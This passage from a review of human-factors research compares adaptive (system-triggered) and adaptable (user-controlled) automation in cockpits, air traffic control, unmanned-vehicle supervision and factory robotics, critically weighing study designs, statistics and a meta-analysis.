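The 1996 experiment tested only handbacks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn combined them with takeovers in a study in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. They recruited 24 pilots, 10 of them qualified to fly on instruments, and divided them into three groups of eight. Each pilot worked for an hour on a modified version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Steering was hard for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, like the take-off, cruise and landing of a flight. The computer monitored the engines, and the pilots had to watch for its failures.

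In the two hard phases, the system held the altitude for one group, so those pilots had to steer in only one dimension. In the easy phase, between minutes 25 and 35, it gave the engine task back to them. Another group got the same kinds of change at the wrong times, with help on steering when it was easy and the engine task back when steering was hard. The control group got neither kind of change. Pilots got a clear signal before each change.

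Pilots with well-timed changes did better than both other groups on all three tasks, and they rated their workload lower. The biggest difference was in catching failures of the engine automation, and it lasted through the final 20 minutes, when the computer was doing the monitoring again. Pilots with badly timed changes did no better than the control group and may have done slightly worse on some measures.

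The badly timed condition makes this experiment valuable because those pilots also had help with steering and spent time monitoring the engines by hand, but gained nothing from either. Human-factors researchers call automation "clumsy" if it reduces the workload when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot, and many cockpit systems had that reputation. Spare attention seems to matter for handbacks in particular, since a pilot who is struggling to steer probably can't learn much from having to monitor the engines again as well.

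The study has two limitations. With eight pilots per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also did not use measurements of the pilots' workload to decide when to switch. Instead, the experimenters set the timetable around the periods when they had made the steering hard. The study therefore shows the benefit of good timing, but not whether a machine could work out the right times for itself.

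Air traffic control allows a similar test, because the number of aircraft gives a rough idea of the workload. In an experiment that Hilburn and colleagues published in 1997, controllers used a decision aid that suggested the best descent paths for arriving aircraft. According to the summary in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, bodily measures showed lower workload when the aid was available only in heavy traffic than when it was available only in light traffic or throughout. The difference from the permanent aid is surprising, since controllers who had it got the same help in heavy traffic and could presumably have ignored it the rest of the time. One possible explanation is that controllers have to do some checking of the aid whenever it is available.

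Timing isn't always the most important thing, and switching a machine on at the right moment may not help much if it is doing the wrong part of the job. David Kaber and Endsley published an experiment in 2004 that varied both how much of a task the machine did and when it did it. Feigh and colleagues report that the level of automation had the larger effect on performance, and that the best combination depended on the measure. Johnson adds that overall output depended mainly on the level, while alternating between manual and automated periods improved performance on a secondary monitoring task.

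### Reading workload from the brain

A system with no prepared schedule has to time its takeovers by estimating the person's state while she works. The best-known attempts use an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the 1990s Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA built a system that calculated an "engagement index" from the EEG while a person did a tracking task. The index divides the strength of the faster beta waves, which are associated with alertness, by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves.

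Prinzel, Frederick Freeman and others developed the system further. It used negative feedback, acting against any change it detected, as a thermostat does. The computer took over the tracking when the index rose and gave it back when the index fell. Feigh and colleagues report that this improved performance and reduced workload on simple tracking tasks in a study published in 2000.

That is encouraging, but tracking is close to an ideal case because the task can change hands instantly without explanation, and the person doesn't have to remember anything from one period to the next. An engagement index also doesn't show why someone is concentrating hard. She may be overwhelmed, or the work may be going well, in which case a takeover would be a nuisance.

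In a 2007 experiment, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested the approach on a more complex task, controlling simulated unmanned aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, estimated each person's workload from bodily signals. Performance improved more when help came on in response to high estimated workload than when it came on at random. It improved most when Wilson and Russell adjusted, for each person, the level of difficulty that triggered help. Like the badly timed condition in the pilot study, the random condition rules out the possibility that help would have worked as well at any time.

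These systems are all designed to prevent boredom as well as overload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people's workload within a proper range, because attention slips when there is too little to do. An automatic system should therefore do less when the person isn't busy. Commercial pressures might well push a designer the other way, since few customers would ask for a product that gives work back to them when they have time for it.

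### Supervising two unmanned vehicles

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is one of the more detailed comparisons of manual, fixed and adaptive conditions. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each ran 12 simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one unmanned aircraft and one unmanned ground vehicle. They had to identify 20 targets that the aircraft found, decide what to do each time the ground vehicle stopped, and answer radio messages addressed to them. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which happened eight times in each mission, and they missed most of the moves.

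The automation, when on, identified the aircraft's targets. In the manual condition it stayed off. In the fixed condition, which the researchers called static, it came on halfway through the mission for everybody. In the adaptive condition it came on halfway through only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the four icon changes so far. The experimenters also made the radio task easy in some missions and hard in others.

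| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call after the halfway point | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Rated workload for the mission, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive condition did significantly better than the fixed one on everything in the table except the questions about the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues asked only two of those in each half of a mission, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They attribute the advantage to the system giving help only to people who needed it.

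It is hard to see how this could be the reason. In the adaptive condition, the aid came on for every participant in the missions with the hard radio task. With the easy radio task, it stayed off for three people the first time and one person the second time. The aid therefore came on halfway through in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, as it did in the fixed condition. Leaving out the people who didn't get the aid made no difference to the statistical results. The article describes no other difference in what participants experienced, yet in the adaptive condition they noticed 15 percentage points more of the icon changes and rated their workload almost nine points lower.

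Something other than the trigger must have produced most of that gap, possibly chance. The comparison with the manual condition is much more reliable, but it shows only that automatic target recognition helps someone who has four tasks to do.

In the first run with the easy radio task, the three people who didn't get the aid had noticed more icon changes in the first half than the other 13. In the second half, the two groups were about equal, and the researchers also conclude from this that the aid had brought the 13 up to the level of the three. It may have done so, since the 13 also did better with the aid than in the manual condition. But the gap would have narrowed somewhat anyway, because four icon changes are too few to measure anyone's ability. A person who notices a quarter of such changes on average will still catch at least two out of four about 26 per cent of the time, and the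 system would then withhold its help. People chosen for an unusually good first half will tend to do less well in the second, which also narrows the gap.

The studies also use labels inconsistently. In the 1996 study, a change that came at the same time for everyone counted as a form of adaptive automation, but in the 2009 study it was the fixed condition used for comparison with adaptive automation. Anyone combining results on adaptive versus static automation has to decide which category such a schedule belongs in.

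### Pooling the experiments

Johnson's meta-analysis tries to combine the results of experiments from 2000 to 2025, so it leaves out the 1990s studies of handbacks and timing. Johnson selected about 50 articles from 280 database records to read in full and kept 35 studies. Each had to compare an adaptive condition with manual work or fixed automation.

To combine studies that use different scales, Johnson converts their results to a measure called Hedges' g. This is the difference between the averages in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A small correction prevents studies with few participants from exaggerating the effect. For two separate groups with N people in total,

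g = (difference between the averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)).

Suppose average workload is 50 with fixed automation and 40 with adaptive automation, and the standard deviation is 20. The uncorrected effect is 0.5, and with eight people in each group, the correction reduces it to about 0.47. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average person in the adaptive condition does better than about 69 per cent of people in the fixed condition.

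| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average person does better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety, including situation awareness and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload (a positive g means less of it) | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | about 0.40 | not given | 66% |

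These gains would be worthwhile, and their direction agrees with the individual experiments. Johnson finds that the most consistent benefit is lower workload, which nearly all the studies using ratings such as NASA-TLX reported. Performance improved in only around half of the studies. None of the reviewed studies measured people's skills over the long term, and only two tested people doing the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

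The numbers may be unreliable. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate. An interval's width depends on how many studies measured the outcome and how much their results differ, so three different outcomes are unlikely to have intervals of the same width without heavy rounding. In the method section, Johnson promises the standard statistics on how much the studies disagree, but the results don't include them. The article also doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't repeat the calculation. Two of the studies it cites on workload, from 2018 and 2020, are missing from its references.

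Johnson's comparison also pools manual work with fixed automation, so a large effect could arise mainly because automation is better than none. In the reconnaissance experiment, people in the adaptive condition noticed 35 percentage points more of the icon changes than with manual work, but 15 points more than with fixed automation.

Johnson says that the kind of trigger made a significant difference. Triggers based on the person's state supposedly gave the strongest gains, followed by those based on events, while performance triggers gave the smallest and least consistent gains. This is plausible, because performance triggers act late and people may dislike a machine that steps in when they falter. But Johnson gives no effect sizes for the three kinds, and calls in the conclusion for open data on individual studies so that researchers can carry out such analyses.

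The review is even less informative about who should decide than its title and total suggest. Johnson counts a condition as adaptive if either the system or the user can initiate the switching, so the pooled effects combine what this report calls adaptive and adaptable automation. The effect on performance (g = 0.35) could come mostly from systems that switched by themselves, mostly from systems that users switched, or equally from both. Johnson coded who had authority in each study (the system, the user or a mixture). Separate estimates for these groups would have helped to answer the question, but the article doesn't report any.

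Johnson nevertheless recommends mixed authority, in which the system may act first and the person can quickly override it. Johnson bases this on the findings about trust and learning, and on the worry that leaving everything to the user would cancel the savings in workload. That may be good advice, but none of the pooled figures measures the difference between such a system and one that waits for the user. Bailey and colleagues did compare system control with user control in 2006, using a system driven by brain signals, and so did Sauer and colleagues in 2012, in an experiment that Johnson cites.

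## Experiments that compare system control with user control

System control and user control are hard to compare fairly because they usually give people different amounts of help at different times. If people do better when the system decides, the reason may be that they had more help. To avoid this problem, some researchers pair each person who controls the automation with a second person, called a yoked control, who gets the same switches at the same moments but has no say in them. Any difference between the two should then come from having the decision to make.

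### The effort of deciding

*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments with yoked partners. In one, NASA's engagement index triggered the switches, and in the other, a person triggered them by pressing the space bar. Each experiment began with 40 students, and the researchers analysed data from 36. Most of the numbers are in the manuscript, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*.

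The students practised for 20 minutes, then did three 15-minute sessions of tracking, fuel management and monitoring on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The computer could take over only the tracking. In the monitoring task, an automatic system corrected faulty gauges, and the students had to catch the ones it missed. After each session, the screen went blank and the students had to recall the readings of some extra gauges, as a measure of situation awareness.

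In the space-bar experiment, half the students could press the bar whenever they wanted the computer to take over tracking for 10 seconds. Their partners got the same 10-second breaks without asking. The students with the space bar rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, against 60.5 for their partners, and their error score on the fuel task was about 43 per cent higher. Both groups had the same help, so these differences probably came from the effort of watching their own performance and deciding when to press. Somewhat surprisingly, choosing their own moments didn't help them. They tracked slightly worse than their partners, though that difference may be chance.

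The students who pressed the bar most often also tracked worst and reported the highest workload. Bailey and colleagues take this as more evidence that pressing the bar distracts people, but someone tracking badly also has more reason to press it.

Most of the students let the computer track for only about 7 per cent of the time, although the researchers had told them to use it as much as they needed. That may have been sensible, because each takeover lasted only 10 seconds, and in Kirlik's model of the helicopter crews, handing over a task isn't worth the effort if the help is brief. Bailey and colleagues took the 10-second figure from the average length of a takeover in the engagement-index experiment, and acknowledge that it may not have suited people who had to ask for each takeover.

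In the engagement-index experiment, half the students had their own brain signals switch the tracking on and off, and their partners got the same schedule of switches. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks or in workload. The index seemed to help the awareness of students whose questionnaire answers suggested they would be complacent about automation. Among these students, those who got a partner's schedule remembered fewer of the gauges.

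Bailey and colleagues then compared the students whose brain signals controlled the tracking with those who had the space bar. The brain-signal group rated their workload about 20 per cent lower, at 58.6. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign students from one pool to the two systems. But the yoked groups, who had no control, gave similar ratings in the two experiments (63.3 and 60.5), so the experiments seem comparable on workload.

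The result for awareness is less certain. The published abstract reports that students with the brain-driven system knew the gauge settings better. In the manuscript, they recalled 68 per cent of the readings and the space-bar group recalled 64 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The two yoked groups, which had no control, recalled 61 and 71 per cent, a larger difference than the one between the groups that Bailey and colleagues were comparing.

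The brain signals themselves may have had little to do with the lower workload. Students whose own signals controlled the switching did not report a significantly lower workload than students who were given someone else's schedule. The main benefit over the space bar was probably not having to decide when to switch. If so, a timer might have worked nearly as well.

A factory experiment also suggests that user control is a little more demanding for people. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski, 2025) analyses data from 27 people who each assembled a gearbox once by hand and then four times with a robot. For one group, the robot moved at full speed when the person's head and hands were at least 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres. A second group set the robot's speed with three buttons. For the third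 group, the robot always ran at 65 per cent of its maximum speed.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the demands of the task at 2.5 on average with the buttons, 1.8 with automatic speed and 1.7 with fixed speed. Only the difference between the buttons and fixed speed was significant. Reported "flow", meaning absorption in the work, averaged 8.5 out of 11 with automatic speed, 6.9 with the buttons and 4.7 with fixed speed. Only the difference between automatic and fixed speed was significant. People felt significantly more autonomy with the buttons than with fixed speed, and nearly as much with automatic speed as with the buttons. Berretta and colleagues suggest that people who understood how the robot reacted to them could control it indirectly, by moving.

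The automatic robot was also faster, averaging 320 seconds per gearbox against 381 with the buttons and 446 at fixed speed. This difference doesn't mean much, because the experimenters let the automatic robot run at full speed whenever the person stood back, which the fixed-speed robot could never do. People with buttons changed the speed only about once on average.

The groups had only 10 people at fixed speed, 11 with the buttons and 6 with the automatic robot. Berretta and colleagues excluded people who could not correctly report how the speed was controlled, so all six people in the automatic group knew that the robot was adapting to them. The robot also did the same jobs throughout, and only its speed changed, so the experiment is weak evidence about takeovers.

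Berretta and colleagues also summarise 2012 work by Kidwell and colleagues on people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Kidwell and colleagues wrote that user control can reduce complacency and improve attention, performance and confidence, but can also increase workload. They concluded that a system that rebalances the workload automatically "might be more effective". Most of the effects they listed favour user control, so this conclusion is odd unless workload matters more than the other effects, as it might for someone supervising several vehicles at once.

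### A system that steps in when people falter

User control did not increase workload in a 2012 experiment by Sauer, Kao and Wastell. They divided 36 people among three arrangements for running a simulated industrial process that was already highly automated. In the first, the system changed who did what when certain events occurred. In the second, it made changes when the person's performance dropped. In the third, people made the changes themselves. Participants trained for three hours and then worked for four, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise meant to create stress.

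None of the arrangements was clearly best for performance. People with user control managed the process more actively and were more self-confident than people in the other two groups. Those with the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

If the system takes over a task only when a person is doing badly, every takeover shows that the person was doing badly, and people may start to worry about the next one. The event trigger also left the decision to the system, but it did not make people more tired or anxious than user control did. So the problem seems to be the performance trigger, not system control in general.

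The lack of a clear winner on performance is less informative. With about a dozen people in each group, two group averages have to differ by roughly 0.85 standard deviations to be significant in a simple test. That is more than twice the performance gain Johnson's meta-analysis reports for adaptive automation as a whole, so a useful difference between the arrangements could easily have gone unnoticed.

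In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) suspected that the benefits of adaptive automation seen in earlier studies might come from the change itself, which could renew people's attention. In their US Air Force experiment, the level of automation changed with the person's performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, although the performance trigger produced significantly more changes. Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with yoked participants, so that both groups would have the same number of changes.

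Like the engagement-index experiment, this result casts doubt on the value of elaborate triggers. But it conflicts with Wilson and Russell's finding that triggers worked better than random timing, most of all when adjusted to each person. A trigger may have to be quite accurate before it works better than a timer.

Even an accurate trigger may not be enough to justify a takeover. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a recent critical review, distinguishes several claims that researchers tend to treat as one. A signal may be measured correctly without identifying a mental state such as overload. Someone may be overloaded without being about to make a harmful mistake. Even if a mistake is likely, taking the task away may not be the right response. In Sauer's experiment, a drop in performance may have been a reliable sign of trouble, but a takeover could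 still have made people feel worse.

### Asking the pilot first

In the experiments so far, either the system both noticed the need for a change and made it, or the user had to do both. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report for the US Army by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested consent-based handover on 24 Army pilots who averaged about 2,600 flying hours.

Each pilot did four 10-minute sessions on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, including the radio calls. The computer could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers deliberately made it mediocre, with a target score of 85 per cent on tracking and 80 per cent on the other tasks. This was about as good as a beginner or slightly better, so handing over every task was not always the best plan.

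The trigger was a workload model with a score for each of 192 combinations of things that could be happening in the four tasks. During a session, the software used these scores to calculate recent workload and, because it had the script, could predict workload five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal should help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back.

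In what the report calls forced handover, the software made the change, and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it. In voluntary handover, the system made suggestions and the pilot decided whether to follow them. A switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back. No condition required pilots to notice for themselves that they needed help, so the experiment supports asking for the user's consent but doesn't test user control without prompts from the system.

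Pilots did both kinds of handover with an "opaque" display, which showed only the switches, and with a "transparent" one, which added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. The panel also let pilots partly adjust how the system made decisions, so it gave them more control as well as more information.

Vogl and colleagues report the size of their effects as η² (eta squared), which is the share of the variation in the scores that a condition accounts for. When every person goes through both conditions, the calculation leaves out the fact that some people score higher than others throughout:

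η² = variation due to the condition ÷ (variation due to the condition + unexplained variation).

η² is roughly m² ÷ (m² + s²), where m is the average change in a person's score between two conditions and s is the standard deviation of those changes. It is large if most people change in the same direction by a similar amount. Voluntary handover had an η² of .58 for situation awareness and .34 for trust, which correspond to average improvements of about 1.15 and 0.7 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 87 per cent of pilots had better situation awareness with voluntary handover, and about 76 per cent had more trust.

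Those effects are large, but it isn't clear what outcome they refer to. Vogl and colleagues took ten measures of awareness and reduced them statistically to seven components. But their published results look like those of a test on one score per pilot, and they don't explain how they got from seven components to one score. The averages for the separate measures are easier to interpret.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
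|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions (out of 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception questions (out of 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Questions about what comes next (out of 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task (out of 100) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Rated workload, NASA-TLX (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

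Voluntary handover clearly improved pilots' answers to comprehension questions. But the report's example of such a question is which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and pilots who had worked the switches themselves would naturally remember that better. Knowing what the automation is doing is useful, but it is a narrower benefit than understanding the whole situation.

Pilots with voluntary handover were also significantly worse at perception questions, such as which warning lights were on, perhaps because they were looking at the switches. Four of the ten awareness measures differed significantly between the two kinds of handover, and only two of those four favoured voluntary handover. Similarly, if the translator in the earlier example approves each invoice, she will know which ones have gone out, but she might miss an email while she is doing it.

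Pilots' average score on the radio task was about 44 with forced handover and 69 with voluntary handover, while their scores on the other three tasks did not differ significantly. The software may sometimes have taken or returned the radio in the middle of a message, which pilots would avoid if they had the choice.

The pilots rated their workload almost the same for both kinds of handover, so answering the system's proposals did not noticeably burden them. In the space-bar experiment, by contrast, user control added 13 points to the students' rated workload. Both groups had to press or click something, but the students also had to notice when they needed help, which the software did for the pilots. Most of the burden may therefore come from noticing when help is needed, although experienced pilots may also handle an extra task better than students do.

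Forced handover controlled the modelled workload, which varied much less from pilot to pilot (standard deviation about 1.4) than with voluntary handover (over 8). Yet the pilots didn't feel any less busy, which suggests that the model didn't measure the workload they experienced. The forced condition also probably had a better trigger than a cockpit system would have today, because a real aircraft would have to estimate workload without a script.

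#### Trust and transparency

Pilots' scores on the trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the two kinds of handover. The only separate measure of trust that did was how much pilots looked at the fuel task while the computer was managing it. They looked at it about half as much with voluntary handover, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust.

Pilots could equally have looked less out of complacency, because the automation was designed to perform well below 100 per cent. To show that trust was calibrated, the researchers would need evidence that pilots looked away when the automation was right and checked when it was wrong. Pilots with forced handover had another reason to keep looking, since the software could hand the fuel task back at any moment and they would need to know the state of the tanks. By the report's measure, pilots relied on the automation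 only 6 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, so the researchers had little behaviour from which to judge their trust.

Pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed between the transparent and opaque displays. The two separate measures that did differ significantly were efficiency at doing several tasks at once and performance on the warning lights, and both were better with the transparent display, according to the report's table of averages. The report nevertheless concludes that transparent displays increased workload, with an η² of .35. It advises the Army to use opaque displays by default and to offer explanations mainly in training or on request.

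Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, and they may have overlooked the reversal when they interpreted the results. The same kind of conflict occurs in the awareness results, where they write that participants answered questions about what comes next better with opaque displays, but the averages are much higher for transparent displays. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the advice about opaque displays has little support.

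It also conflicts with other research. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that more transparency typically makes people more accurate in deciding when to rely on automation, but can also make them too ready to agree with the automation. They tested a compromise in which operators choose how much information to see.

The recommendation on handovers has stronger evidence. Vogl and colleagues propose "autonomy-by-consent", with forced takeovers only in emergencies and a quick way for the pilot to regain control. Their experiment supports this over a system that the pilot can't overrule. It did not test the intermediate arrangement that many designers would prefer, in which the system acts at once and the pilot can reverse the change.

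### Calhoun's case for user control

One of Kidwell's co-authors, Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, later argued firmly for user control in her 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. According to Berretta and colleagues' summary, she argues that people should have the authority to change the level of automation. Automatic changes that seem unpredictable or unreasonable can irritate people, reduce their awareness and make them less willing to accept the system.

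Calhoun also found that publications on adaptive automation outnumber those on adaptable automation by about ten to one. Researchers have spent decades improving triggers and far less time making it easy for users to switch. She therefore calls for experiments on adaptable automation with "efficient interface design".

This is a good answer to the space-bar experiment. A button that gives 10 seconds of help is a very inefficient interface, and a user who could say "track until I tell you to stop" might have found the decision much less burdensome. But the answer also weakens the review's conclusion, because if the existing comparisons used poor interfaces, they can't show that user control is better either. The case for user control then depends on interfaces that researchers haven't yet tested against a good adaptive system.

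Some of the laboratory's own work fits Calhoun's view. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an aid for operators who switch between the cameras of two unmanned aircraft. An abrupt cut to the new picture disorients them, so the aid zooms out to an overhead view and then down to the second camera's view. In the automatic version, the overhead view lasted two seconds. In the other version, operators could move the view around and press a button when they were ready to zoom in.

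Both versions gave operators a chance to orient themselves, and the results suggested leaving the overhead view under their control. Deciding when to use it took little effort because it was part of what they were already doing. Ruff and Calhoun add that a longer automatic pause might work just as well, so the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than control.

Their other experiments point to a problem with flexible automation, whoever controls it. Operators had to assign new jobs to several unmanned aircraft and then plan new routes for them. They were faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Ruff and Calhoun warn that adjusting the automation separately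 for each task could cancel out the reduction in workload.

A user who makes the changes herself should be less prone to such errors, and the Army pilots' comprehension scores support this. But the pilots did not have to remember a setting for long, and someone who switched on an automation an hour ago can easily forget that it is on.

Calhoun sees promise in hybrids of system control and user control. In *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface*, de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues describe a system for controlling unmanned aircraft that combines delegation by the user with an adaptive interface. The Army's voluntary handover is a simpler hybrid, in which the system suggests when to hand over a task and the pilot decides whether to do it.

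### Where the results disagree

The table lists what each comparison found. A dash means that there is no comparison to report.

| Study | User's part in the decision | Performance | Workload | Awareness or involvement | Trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Presses a key for 10 seconds of help | No significant difference between the systems, but worse fuel management with user control than for yoked partners | Lower with system control | Better with system control in the published abstract, but not significantly in the manuscript | – |
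| Sauer and colleagues | Changes the automation directly | No clear difference | Higher with the performance trigger than with user control or the event trigger | More active management with user control | More self-confidence with user control |
| Kidwell and colleagues, as summarised by Berretta and colleagues | Changes the level of automation | Can be better with user control | Can be higher with user control | Can be better with user control | Can be higher with user control |
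| Berretta and colleagues | Sets the robot's speed | Faster with system control, partly by design | No significant difference between system and user control | – | No significant difference |
| Vogl and colleagues | Accepts or refuses proposals | Better radio score with consent, no significant difference on other tasks | No significant difference | Better comprehension but worse perception with consent | Less watching of one automated task with consent, no difference on questionnaires |

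An experiment has isolated the cause of only one of the disagreements. Sauer and colleagues compared two triggers under otherwise similar conditions, and people found the performance trigger more stressful than user control, but not the other trigger. If the researchers had tested only the performance trigger, their experiment would have seemed to clearly favor user control. A result about "adaptive automation" and workload can therefore depend on which trigger the researchers chose.

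Bailey and Sauer disagree about how much work user control adds, probably because their tasks and training differed. Bailey's students had practised for 20 minutes and were steering a moving target by hand, so deciding took their attention off the target. Sauer's participants had trained for three hours and were supervising a process that largely ran itself, so they could usually think about the automation without neglecting something else. This is an inference from comparing two experiments. Neither varied the training or the pace of the task, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

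The studies mostly did not find differences in performance, and their weak designs are enough to explain this. Bailey's final comparison had 18 people in each group, Sauer's had about 12, and Berretta's had 6 in one group and 11 in the other. Berretta's one significant difference in speed is partly due to how fast the experimenters let each robot go. The Army experiment was more sensitive because it compared each pilot's own results across all four conditions, and it found a large improvement in the radio score. Bailey's space-bar experiment also found a significant difference on the fuel task, but between students with the space bar and their yoked partners, not between the two systems.

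The results for awareness conflict partly because researchers measured different things. Bailey and colleagues tested perception by asking people for gauge readings, while the strongest Army result concerns comprehension. On perception alone, the two experiments agree more than their main findings suggest. The Army pilots did worse when they had to consider each handover, and Bailey's published result also favours the system that didn't require people to decide.

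## Experiments on how well people choose what to delegate

People who control the automation can still use it badly, by keeping tasks that the machine would do better or handing over tasks that they would have got right themselves. Researchers who compared user control with system control mostly measured how well people did overall, so their results don't show whether each handover was a good idea. Others have studied what makes people switch an aid on and whether they hand over the right tasks.

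### Trust and self-confidence

The best-known explanation comes from John Lee and Neville Moray, who in the early 1990s had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant either by hand or with automatic controllers. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted their own ability to do the job, and to work by hand when they were more confident in themselves. A translator who thinks her agent is quite good at chasing invoices may therefore still chase them all herself because she thinks she is better at it.

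*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this idea. In the first, about 150 students dispatched trucks when they were full of packages, while also matching letter codes on other packages. An aid could flash the word "DISPATCH" for a full truck, though it got two of every 15 trucks wrong. The students tried the job with and without the aid, then chose whether to have it on for the next block. They did this once with easy codes and once with codes that were hard to tell apart.

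The harder codes lowered accuracy on both tasks, and the students noticed the extra work. But they were no less confident that they could dispatch trucks by hand, and no more likely to switch on the aid. Users and non-users differed in how far their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the aid. This gap was largest among students who never used the aid and smallest among those who used it both times. Patton asked about trust and confidence only after each choice, so some students may have felt more confident because they had just managed without help.

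Students who had first done the job by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with the aid, perhaps because they had noticed the difference when they began using it.

Patton's other two experiments used a game in which people steered a ship and had to work out which of the surrounding ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted likely candidates. In the later experiment, 86 people played with 2, 15 or 28 other ships.

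| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Rated difficulty, out of 5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Use of the aid when people had the choice | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Here people did ask for more help when the task got harder, and the gap between their trust in the aid and their self-confidence changed accordingly. Nearly all of that change was in self-confidence, since trust stayed about the same. But the gap is a weak predictor of what a particular person will do. Its correlation with use of the aid was 0.32, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

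Self-confidence is also a poor guide to ability. It correlated at 0.34 with how well people did without the aid. When the number of ships rose from 15 to 28, accuracy fell significantly but self-confidence didn't, so people seem to have lost track of how badly they were doing once the task was hard enough.

In the earlier ship experiment, the aid raised accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent. The benefit did not differ significantly with the number of ships, so the best policy was to leave the aid on all the time. People used it in only 52 per cent of trials with five ships, compared with 63 per cent with 20, even though it highlighted the right ship 89 per cent of the time with five ships and 62 per cent with 20. People who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the aid than people who did well, although with 50 participants Patton could have missed a modest relationship.

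These results bear on Calhoun's argument that user control needs more efficient interfaces. The switch in the ship game was about as efficient as a switch can be, because one click turned on the aid for the rest of the trial. That almost eliminated the fixed effort of handing over a task, which explained much in Kirlik's helicopter model. People still left the aid off in many trials where it would probably have helped them, though some may have forgotten it because the switch went back to "off" after every trial.

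### Staying with one setting

Some experiments have found that the reliability of automation doesn't affect how much people choose to delegate, although a sensible user would take it into account. Patton's review of earlier work describes a 2016 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which people tended to pick a level of automation and stay with it however reliable the automation was, even though one of the levels was no automation at all. In later studies by the same group, reliability affected how much people over-relied on the automation, but again not which level they preferred. However, De Vries and colleagues reported in 2003 that people used a route-planning aid more when it was more reliable.

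Patton suggests that choosing between several levels is too much effort for people who are new to a task. In a 1995 study, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than beginners did. But people who switch often tend to perform worse, as they did in Bailey's space-bar experiment.

People also differ in how much help they want. Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, gave 303 students a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and to shift attention between tasks. They picked 18 students with low scores and 18 with high scores for an experiment. The students had to tell short flashes and tones from slightly longer ones, with help available from a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. They could work alone, answer first and then see the machine's answer, let the machine's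 answer stand unless they vetoed it within three seconds, or split the signals between the last two arrangements.

Almost nobody wanted to split the signals. Students with low attentional control spent 44 per cent of their time letting the machine answer, compared with 29 per cent for the others. This is the expected direction, but the difference in preferences between the groups was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence for tailoring automation to people's attention.

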